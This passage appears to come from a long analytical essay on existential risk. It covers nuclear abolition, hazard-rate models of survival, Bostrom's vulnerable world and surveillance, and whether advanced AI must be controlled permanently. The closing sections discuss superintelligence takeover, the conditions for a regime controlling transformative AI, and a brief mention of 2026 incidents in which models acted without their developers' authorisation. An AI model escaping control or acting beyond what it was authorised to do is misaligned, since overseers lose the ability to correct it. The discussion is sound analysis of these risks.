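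The strategist Herman Kahn, whom Ford quotes, thought the danger from hidden bombs was a reason not to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Ten secret weapons could be decisive against a rival that has none, but would matter little against one that openly has a few hundred. Kenneth Waltz trusted nuclear weapons to deter, but doubted that factories for making them could deter at all. He feared that an aggressor could seize a city before its rivals had rearmed, and then keep it because nobody would start a nuclear war to get it back.

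Michael Mazarr, who edited a study of these "virtual" arsenals, responded to such fears by arguing that countries were very unlikely to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford finds this unconvincing, since the first country to rearm would have a strong reason to strike before its rival caught up. Protecting the factories, perhaps by scattering them or putting them deep underground, would weaken that reason but also make the factories harder to inspect.

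Some supporters of disarmament object to Schell's plan for another reason. Harald Müller, whom Ford also quotes, warns that it would keep employing the people who have an interest in preventing full abolition. To keep a reliable ability to rebuild its weapons, a government would have to train new bomb designers in every generation, which would bring back much of the work of managing an arsenal.

### Comparing the two worlds

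In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell admits that a world without nuclear weapons would have large and real dangers, and that if Russia broke the agreement, nobody could stop it except by rearming. He asks critics to weigh those dangers against the ones that exist now, which means comparing two hazard rates.

With today's arsenals, the yearly risk of nuclear war might be between the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent and Martin Hellman's 1 per cent. In a disarmed world, it would be roughly the yearly chance that a race to rearm begins, multiplied by the chance that the race ends in nuclear war. The table shows how high that second chance could be before abolition became riskier than keeping today's arsenals.

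| Yearly risk with today's arsenals | Break-even chance of war per race, with one race every 50 years | The same, with one race every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Hellman) | 50% | 20% |
| 0.25% (experts) | 12.5% | 5% |
| 0.05% (superforecasters) | 2.5% | 1% |

Someone who accepts Hellman's estimate can support abolition while sharing much of Schelling's pessimism about races. To support abolition, someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure would need to expect 39 out of 40 races to end without a nuclear war, even if races came only twice a century. The comparison is fair only if both risks refer to wars of the same size, and Hellman's estimate is for a larger war than the other two estimates.

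South Asia provided the closest thing to a test of Schell's idea. By 1993, according to the director of the CIA, India and Pakistan could each assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, but neither openly had any. They had already got through a serious crisis over Kashmir in 1990 without using or openly deploying them. Then India tested bombs on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests seventeen days later, as Schell would have predicted. No war followed immediately, but the undeclared arrangement had lasted only about a decade, and the two countries fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999.

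Past wars also offer evidence about whether a government would use a nuclear monopoly. Schelling asks whether any government would lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons, and wars listed in his own article suggest that some would. The United States failed in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, although their enemies had none. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, also objects that Schelling treats the weapons as irresistible in a major crisis. But defeat in Vietnam or Afghanistan did not threaten the losing state's survival. Schelling counts about eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, which is too few to rule out a chance of use as high as 31 per cent per war.

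Schelling's fear that countries would attack each other's nuclear sites has more support. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran. These attacks didn't start a nuclear war, but none of the countries attacked was about to finish a bomb and use it in reply.

How often races would begin depends partly on how often major wars threatened. Waltz believed that disarmament would "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III". *Sagan Responds* quotes this phrase, then argues that Waltz exaggerates how much peace the bomb has brought. The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945 and none since. Nuclear weapons may explain this, but so may alliances, trade or the memory of those wars, and nobody can rerun the period without the bomb. If Waltz is right, the comparison must also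 include conventional wars. The Second World War killed about 70 million people, and the two atomic bombs caused well under 1 per cent of those deaths.

Even if abolition made some nuclear use more likely, it could make a war large enough to threaten civilisation much less likely. The winner of a race to rearm would begin with a handful of bombs, whereas the present nuclear powers could fire thousands. The United States did not have 1,000 warheads until about 1953, eight years after Hiroshima. But the risk of a large war stays low only if countries can't rebuild many weapons quickly. Ford describes a 1993 RAND study whose researchers imagined major powers ready to rebuild hundreds of warheads, or even one or two thousand, within months. That capacity would remove much of the benefit of abolition.

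Getting to zero would also carry a step risk, because governments might fight over suspected cheating while dismantling their weapons. Suppose abolition cut the yearly risk from 0.25 to 0.1 per cent, but the transition carried a 3 per cent chance of war. The agreement would then have to last about twenty years to prevent as much risk as it caused.

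## Whether progress will bring the danger down

A civilisation can hope to last indefinitely only if its hazard rate falls fast enough. Bans lower the rate only where governments can keep them in force. Progress might also lower it, through wiser governments, better defences or greater wealth, but progress created most of the danger.

### The time of perils

The *time of perils* hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The name comes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), by the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined intelligent life on many planets discovering science and suddenly gaining the power to destroy itself. In his account, some civilisations limit what people may do with that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others die.

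Parfit made a similar claim in *On What Matters* (2011), writing that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, agrees with Sagan that the underlying problem is a lack of wisdom.

None of them gave much detail about what would bring the risk down. The researcher Carl Shulman did so in a 2022 comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the EA Forum. He thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, if civilisation lasts that long, for seven reasons:

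- Wealth and technology will protect people from every natural disaster.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation will stop any disease, natural or engineered.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to live through the nuclear winter that follows.
- Local production will let an economy regrow after its supply chains break.
- Space colonies will survive disasters on Earth.
- AI systems with the right goals will block those with the wrong ones.
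- Advanced technology will make policies permanent. For example, AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

The first five would make humanity harder to kill, and none seems physically impossible. But a defence has to be in place before the attack, and Sotos gave reasons to expect defences against new pathogens to lag. The last two reasons depend on AI being trustworthy, which is a separate dispute.

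### Thorstad's argument

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) addresses people who think that existential risk is very high, for instance 20 per cent this century, and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. He argues that the first belief undermines the second unless the risk will soon fall sharply.

He starts with a model by Ord and Tom Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, every century carries the same risk, r, and nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then

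v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later centuries. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, they have the value of this century, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

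f × r × v/r = f × v

Because r cancels out, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how large the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century. If the risk is 0.2 per cent, the same cut adds 0.02 points, but the future is worth 500 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century.

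Thorstad then tests whether other assumptions would make reducing a high risk enormously valuable. If people cut the risk by one percentage point instead of by a fraction, the cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent, so pessimism makes the cut less valuable. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v. Even an action that cut the risk by 90 per cent in every future century would be worth only 45v.

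The time of perils can produce much larger numbers. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, after which the future is worth V. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The first part can't exceed f × v. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table shows the total, in centuries' worth of value, for a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk.

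| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value is high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. In the best case shown, the risk falls 2,000-fold after two centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, humanity has only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving it.

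Thorstad argues against a view about how much good people can do by reducing risk, but his conditions also apply to the question of whether humanity can live with its technologies. If the danger is as high as the pessimists believe, it has to fall soon and by a large factor, or humanity will probably not last long.

### Doubts about wisdom and space settlement

People who think existential risk is high usually attribute it to how powerful technology has become. Future technology will be more powerful still, and Thorstad points out that the same reasoning might therefore predict a higher risk later. Anyone who expects the risk to fall needs a reason to think people will get better at controlling technology faster than it gets more dangerous.

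Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that this hope lacks detail, and that the familiar kinds of improvement are too small. Elected governments can't be much more patient than their voters. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people united with all the others, its government would have only twenty times as many people to protect. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the increase would be smaller.

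His argument about unity seems to underestimate how much it could reduce the risk of nuclear war. A world government would care about more people, but it would also have no rival states to deter, which would remove the main reason for keeping nuclear arsenals. That could reduce the risk by much more than twentyfold. The better objection to relying on unity is that nobody has a plausible plan for uniting the world within two centuries.

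Space settlement would help mostly with natural dangers, which Ord puts at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, only 0.06 per cent of his total for existential risk. Colonies on Mars would be a good defence against an asteroid, but Thorstad doubts that they could hold out against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth. He also thinks that anyone who could deliberately infect everyone on Earth could probably get the disease to Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safer because nothing could reach them quickly, but he expects them to take many millennia to establish.

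Thorstad also considers the argument that richer societies will buy more safety, which he thinks is probably the strongest argument for the time of perils hypothesis. He leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the danger.

### Replies to Thorstad

One reply is that the time of perils can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the best case in the table is true, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth at least 16 centuries on average, even if the benefit is negligible in every other case. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something, perhaps space settlement or a benign superintelligence, will secure humanity's long-term survival. Shulman, in his comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, put the chance of reaching such a safe state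 above 50 per cent, and said that the post's argument required near-certainty that humanity would never reach one.

Such uncertainty is a strong reply to Thorstad's claim about value, but it is much less reassuring about survival. A 10 per cent chance of a safe future may justify great effort, but it still leaves a 90 per cent chance that the danger never falls far enough.

Another reply is that most of the risk may come from particular steps, in which case a risk per century is the wrong measure. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt compares such a step to putting up a sail on a boat. Suppose this is the only dangerous moment of the voyage, with a 50 per cent chance that the crew fall overboard, and nobody knows in which century they will try it. If they have gone one century without trying, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance that they try in the next, so the risk for that century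 is about 17 per cent. If that risk recurred every century, the chance of lasting twenty centuries would be less than 3 per cent. But the crew only have to put up the sail once, so the true chance of lasting for ever is 50 per cent.

This example assumes that the risk falls to zero after the step. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons brought a lasting danger. The reply works only for technologies that leave the world safe once people have got through their introduction.

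History partly supports both sides. Existential risk must have been low for most of the past 300,000 years, or humanity would probably not be here. If it is high now, it has risen sharply within a century. People who see this rise as a temporary spike will expect the risk to fall again, while those who think technology causes it will expect it to keep rising as long as technology advances. The record is too short to show which view is right.

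### How faster progress could reduce state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually welcome technological progress. Their December 2024 draft begins with a model without safety policy. The hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, and is always above zero. A higher level may be more or less dangerous than a lower one, since progress brings both engineered diseases and vaccines.

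If technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once. The cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

H = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed) dA

Here "speed" is how fast technology advances at level A. Suppose a society needs 200 years to pass through a dangerous range of technologies, at a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and is perfectly safe afterwards. H is then 0.4, and the chance of surviving is 67 per cent. If progress were twice as fast, the society would spend only 100 years in danger, and its chance of surviving would rise to 82 per cent. At half the speed, it would fall to 45 per cent. If progress stopped partway, the society would face a 0.2 per cent risk every year and would eventually be destroyed.

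The result holds even if faster progress makes the next few decades more dangerous, because the society has to face the same dangerous technologies eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress, so the draft argues that faster progress can't make it more likely. This is true only over an infinite future. A society that stopped at a risk of 0.01 per cent a year would last 10,000 years on average, whereas one that went on to a permanent risk of 1 per cent a year would last about a century after reaching it. The draft acknowledges that faster progress can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way. Stopping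 could be the better choice for people who would be content with 10,000 years.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, who gives up some consumption each year to lower the hazard. The planner might pay for disease detection or forbid a profitable but risky technology.

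In the main example, every new technology raises the hazard unless the planner responds. But a society could bring the hazard down by keeping its consumption fixed and spending everything it gained from new technology on safety. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and need the extra consumption. Later, people have most of what they want and much more to lose, so the planner spends a growing share on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality. Others have applied it to pollution.

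Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

- If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero and catastrophe is certain.
- If γ is exactly 1, so that each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. The yearly risks then add up without limit, so catastrophe is again certain.
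- If γ is above 1, each doubling is worth less than the last. The hazard eventually falls by a steady percentage each year, so humanity has some chance of surviving for ever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature. At that value, once people are very rich, the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples.

A simulation illustrating the curve begins in 1949 and assumes 2 per cent growth a year. In it, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks around 2050, and the chance of surviving for ever from 2024 is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip a decade of risk.

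The formulas and settings in the draft imply that the hazard in this simulation eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, compared with 7 per cent for aviation and 20 per cent in Garwin's series. The hazard would take about 1,800 years to fall from its peak to 0.01 per cent per century, the lowest level in Thorstad's table. The chance of survival is reasonable only because the simulated hazard is low to begin with. A danger that started at 1 per cent a year and fell at the same pace would leave about an 8 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Some of the settings were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the exact figures matter less than how sensitive they are to the settings. Still, the simulation is not an example of the short time of perils that Thorstad thinks his opponents need.

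Growth that slows down may not be enough either. With the same settings, if technology advanced by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, safety spending would grow too slowly and catastrophe would be certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result, in the abstract of the December 2025 version, is that if any risky technology already exists, the speed of progress that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that speed, faster progress would both make people richer and lower the cumulative risk.

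### Whether governments would make the trade

The model's planner chooses the best policy for the whole world, but real governments do not. Thorstad, responding to Aschenbrenner's solo 2020 version, notes that safety is a global public good. A country that pays to reduce existential risk receives only a fraction of the benefit, so each has a reason to let others pay. Thorstad also objects that the 2020 model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most people who worry about existential risk blame technology. The 2024 draft makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which Aschenbrenner and his coauthor think answers this second objection.

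Thorstad's example of asteroid defence is harder to answer. Governments would need new technology to deflect a large asteroid, and couldn't do it just by hiring more people. But the same technology could push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth, and Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea. If safety research creates new dangers, spending more on it may not reduce the total risk.

In a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman also objected that governments buy dangerous weapons largely because they fear being conquered, and that this fear does not fade as people get richer. The nuclear record supports him. China has become much richer since the 1990s and is now adding warheads faster than any other country, while the United States and Russia have let their last arms treaty expire. Airlines became safer as passengers became richer, but they had no military advantage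 to gain from flying dangerous aircraft. Wealth seems more likely to reduce the risk of accidents than the risks that come from rivalry.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, because strict regulation is one of the main ways growth brings safety in their model. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses similar economics but reaches a more cautious conclusion. It argues that if societies give safety more priority over growth as they get richer, that is a reason to take safety more seriously now, and that even a few years spent directing research towards protective technologies could be valuable.

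### When only the dangerous technologies speed up

The argument for speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of dangerous technology and x is the share of the danger that safety measures fail to remove. In this example, x falls with time t on a fixed schedule, as (1 + t)^(−2), because treaties and institutions take time however fast engineers work. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard changes as (1 + t)^(k−2).

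Survival for ever is then possible only if k is below 1. The table shows how much this matters if the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year.

| Growth of dangerous technology | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (k = 0.5) | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Fast (k = 1.5) | 54% | 14% | 0% |

In both rows the yearly hazard keeps falling, so people living under the faster schedule would see the world get safer every year. But the hazard falls too slowly for cumulative risk to level off.

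The counterexample seems closer to real life than the balanced case. Researchers may need only months to invent a new way of making viruses, while governments may take years to agree on a treaty and then fail to pay for its inspectors. The counterexample also suggests favoring some technologies over others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may lower the risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

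### When the danger lies in the steps

Faster progress reduces state risk because it shortens the time spent in danger. It has no such advantage against step risk, the danger that comes from introducing each new technology. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, every step carries a fixed risk, so the total doesn't depend on how quickly people take the steps, though stopping would avoid the remaining ones. In Gan's model of AI laboratories, slowing down reduces step risk only through the extra safety research that people do in the meantime, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

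Taking steps quickly could also make each one more dangerous. In the 2024 draft, the yearly hazard from taking steps is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies that hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time taken, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The total stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2.

A good planner might respond to faster progress by spending more on safety. With the simulation's settings, a brief speed-up would then reduce step risk for any ζ below 5. This result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at no extra cost. Testing sewage for new diseases does this because it protects against every laboratory at once, but safety cabinets don't, because each laboratory needs its own.

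When state risk and step risk both matter, the safest speed lies between the slowest and the fastest. Suppose people need T years to reach a safe level of technology. State risk, which comes from living with existing dangers, adds 0.1 per cent a year to H. Step risk, which comes from the steps towards that level, adds 10/T, so hurrying makes the steps more dangerous.

| Years to reach safety | State risk added to H | Step risk added to H | Chance of survival |
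|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 82% |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 36% |

Taking ten years is as dangerous here as taking a thousand. If existing dangers were ten times smaller, the best time would be about 316 years instead of 100.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the corresponding result from the December 2025 version. Step risk can put an upper limit on the safest rate of growth, but that rate is above zero whenever any state risk exists. The newsletter concludes that risk "is outrun", and that slowing down is safer only under very narrow conditions. This conclusion goes beyond the quoted result, because the safest rate may be positive but still far below the present one. Someone who already thinks progress is too fast can accept the whole argument against permanent stagnation.

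### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom describes a less hopeful possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that almost inevitably destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't reliably forget how to make something.

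His main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large industrial plants can produce. But physicists didn't know in advance that building one would be so difficult. Suppose they had found that anyone could build a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people today.

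The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would do terrible things.

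Cheap weapons are only one kind of vulnerability. A new weapon might give an advantage to whichever state strikes first. A profitable activity might do slight damage each time but cause disaster when millions of people do it, like a worse version of global warming. A technology might also have a danger that nobody notices. Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

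Bostrom counts a catastrophe as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's people or halves world output for more than a decade. Many such catastrophes would not be existential, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity is not likely to go extinct. But a civilisation that recovered would face the same invention again.

The economic argument for speed is much weaker if there is a black ball ahead, because destruction would be close to certain at some future level of technology, and wealth would help only if it could buy a defence. In Sotos's terms, the number of actors able to end civilisation would jump from a few to millions, so each would have to be at least hundreds of thousands of times less likely to do it for the total risk to stay the same.

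Nobody knows whether Bostrom's urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The synthesis of horsepox for about $100,000 suggests that some dangerous abilities are becoming cheap, although experts disagree about how many people could copy it. But nuclear weapons are still hard to make after eighty years. The urn image also leaves out that some inventions protect against others and that governments can choose which research to fund. Bostrom supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though he doubts that this would be enough by itself.

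### The price of watching everyone

For a weapon that anybody could build at home, Bostrom thinks the police would need to prevent nearly every attempt. He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts an officer when somebody seems to be building a forbidden device. He presents this as an extreme measure for an extreme case, and acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it.

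Such abuse could itself be an existential catastrophe. A government that can hear every conversation could stop any opposition before it formed, and might rule for ever. Suppose the system cut the yearly risk of devastation from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent but carried a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of being taken over by a permanent dictator. If both outcomes were equally final, the total risk would rise to 0.11 per cent a year. Limits on who may see the recordings would help, but the people in charge would have to obey them in every generation.

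False alarms are another problem. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would have to investigate about 8,000 innocent people. Real attempts would be so rare that officers might stop taking alarms seriously, as the Coast Guard staff at Valdez stopped watching their radar.

The surveillance system also wouldn't restrain the governments that ran it. If the danger comes from states that gain by striking first, watching ordinary citizens does little. For that case, Bostrom proposes stronger global governance. This would need the cooperation that governments have failed to achieve over nuclear weapons, and if a world government became oppressive, people would have no other country to escape to.

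Less intrusive measures might be enough for some dangers. Governments could require companies that make DNA to check every order, which would affect a few suppliers instead of everyone. Shulman's cheap detectors and barriers would protect people from a disease without anyone having to know who was planning to release it. These options work only if the dangerous technology needs an unusual ingredient or a defence against it exists, and neither is true of easy nukes.

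The AI police in the last item on Shulman's list would enforce bans for billions of years, which is very close to what Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need. Machines might not get bored or lose their funding as human guards do, but before giving them that much power, people would have to be sure of the machines' goals and of whoever set them.

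## Whether advanced AI is a danger to pass through or to manage for good

Two of Shulman's reasons for expecting existential risk to fall depend on AI systems that people can trust. Such systems might help people control engineered diseases and nuclear weapons much better than they do now. Advanced AI that people can't trust would be another ongoing danger, and possibly the worst one.

Long-term survival depends heavily on how much danger remains after people build superintelligence. Suppose creating it carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the world is safe afterwards, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years is 90 per cent. If people then have to keep controlling the superintelligence, at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is only 33 per cent. After about 105 years, the yearly risks would have added as much to H as creating it did.

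### A danger that ends after one step

Extinction is an "attractor state", a condition that a civilisation can't leave once it enters. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that a secure and flourishing future might be another. Casper's 2022 post *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* describes the resulting hope that if people get AI right once, they may have solved their last great problem.

Developing advanced AI safely would require *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. An aligned superintelligence could help catch reckless developers, design vaccines and check that rival governments kept their treaties. AI would then be a step risk that also ended several state risks.

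In a comment on Casper's 2025 essay on AI safety as a permanent task, one reader argued that smarter people could solve most failures of cooperation, so systems far more capable than humans would not face today's institutional problems. The reader expected the dangerous period to last a few decades at most, after which humanity would hand over control to some kind of successor. The reader assumed that people alive today would have little influence after the handover, but not that it would go well.

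Greater intelligence might not be enough, though. The governments that let New START expire had clever advisers, but they wanted different things and didn't trust each other. Two very capable AI systems working for rival governments might find better bargains, but they might also design better weapons. The hope is more plausible if all the powerful systems share the same aims, or if one group controls them all, but then a mistake in those aims could be permanent.

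A commenter on Casper's 2022 post argued more modestly that solving alignment would buy an unknown amount of time before the next thing went wrong. AI might give many more people access to destructive technologies. A longer delay would allow governments to change more. The commenter saw this as a general problem of governing destructive technology, with AI as only one example. On this view, the step is worth taking safely, but a state risk would remain afterward.

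### What it would take to end the risk

Casper's 2022 post concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to do catastrophically dangerous things. He calls the people or systems that control it the "regime", and argues that the danger ends only if the regime meets four conditions:

- It is exclusive, so nobody who would cause havoc can join it or build a rival system.
- It is benevolent, and tries to secure a good future for everyone.
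- It is stable, so nobody overthrows it and it doesn't become corrupt.
- It succeeds at alignment.

The body of the post adds resilience, the ability to survive disasters that happen anyway.

Exclusivity looks hard because developers copy each other quickly. Casper points out that five groups released similar image generators between April and November 2022. A leading company that wanted to keep its rivals out might also have to break the law, since many countries forbid spying and restrict monopolies. On benevolence, he notes that companies often endanger the planet for profit, and that great wealth hasn't made most billionaires altruistic.

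If the four conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four would be 41 per cent. But they aren't independent. A regime strong enough to exclude every rival would probably be more stable, but it would also have less reason to stay benevolent, because nobody could force it to. Bostrom's surveillance state has the same problem.

Stability also has to last, so a single probability doesn't describe it well. Casper says the longest-lasting continuous government was the Republic of Venice, at 1,100 years. A regime with an average lifetime of 1,100 years and a constant yearly chance of ending would have about one chance in 9,000 of lasting 10,000 years. AI might make a regime far more durable than any human government, which would be welcome only if the regime were good.

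Alignment research helps mainly with the last condition. One commenter argued that it could also help with benevolence, and Casper partly agreed, because cheaper safety would help careful developers compete. But he added that a powerful system perfectly aligned with a terrorist's goals would be very bad.

### Safety as a permanent job

By 2025 Casper had stopped looking for a way to end the danger. If humanity survives transformative AI, he argued, either one coalition will monopolise it or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years in the 1940s, and it didn't take over the world. If AI spreads, some of the people who control it will almost certainly be malicious or reckless.

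Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have nearly solved the "alignment" problem. Reactors reliably make electricity, and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. People still live in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. He therefore wants governments to build up their own expertise, make developers more open and accountable, and prepare for disasters. He also thinks better alignment techniques can do harm by speeding up AI development and making systems more useful to people who would misuse them.

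A commenter replied that this undervalues alignment. The commenter argued that to avoid extinction, people must either never build superintelligence, or both invent adequate safety practices and get everyone to follow them. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without the strictest containment, but that doesn't mean inventing strict containment was a waste of effort. Casper answered that he wasn't against alignment research. He thought it more likely than not that developers were already good enough at it, and that the leading companies gave it too much attention compared with everything else.

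The two disagree about which failure is more likely. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, Casper's comparison with nuclear weapons is a good one and the main danger is the owners. If the systems don't, even a well-run institution could lose control of its own system. The incidents of 2026, in which models did things their developers hadn't authorized, make it harder to believe that alignment was already good enough. They don't weaken Casper's case for strong institutions, because outside bodies helped find some of the incidents.

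### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI much as they have kept control of earlier technologies. They count electricity as a normal technology, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

Their argument depends on inventions spreading slowly. A laboratory may invent a new method overnight, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Electric generators hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, adoption is slower still. The delay gives regulators and engineers time to find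 faults while the consequences are small.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but think people can decide how much power to give it. Engineers already know many ways to limit a system. They can give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Unsafe products also tend to fail in the market. Waymo, the self-driving car company with the best safety record, did well, while Cruise, which had a worse record, lost its licence and later closed. They concede that the market worked differently for social media, because it is much harder to prove which product caused the harm.

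Because faults will still get through, they want governments to aim for resilience, so that society can absorb a shock and recover. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce and that one flaw could affect everyone at once if everyone relied on the same few models.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a serious case for managing AI over the next few decades, but they say little about managing it forever. They write that they don't know what will come after the world they describe. They also leave out military AI, where Shulman's point about rivalry applies most strongly. Resilience helps only if a failure leaves survivors who can recover.

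One of their recommendations is also hard to reverse. They favour the cautious release of open models, which anyone can download and run, while accepting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say governments should be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

### A system that would have to stay safe for ever

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the steps of his argument and many others from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*.

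One argument that advanced AI can't be guaranteed safe forever is that the most complex software ever written would have to be free of bugs and stay that way for a century or more. Nobody has managed that with any complex program. Mathematical proofs can raise confidence in software but can't provide certainty, and an AI system that changes its own code could invalidate a proof about the earlier version. The system would also face new situations and hostile people, and a single failure might be irreversible.

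Suppose an AI system makes 100 important changes to itself each year. People would have to keep the risk from each change below about 1 in 95,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century.

Still, the comparison with perpetual motion goes too far. Physics rules out a perpetual motion machine, but no law prevents a hazard rate from falling, and Eubanks showed that surviving forever is possible if the cumulative risk is finite. Most bugs also aren't fatal. Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee safety, but that is also true of reactors. His more worrying point is that a self-modifying system might keep creating new risks as fast as people removed old ones.

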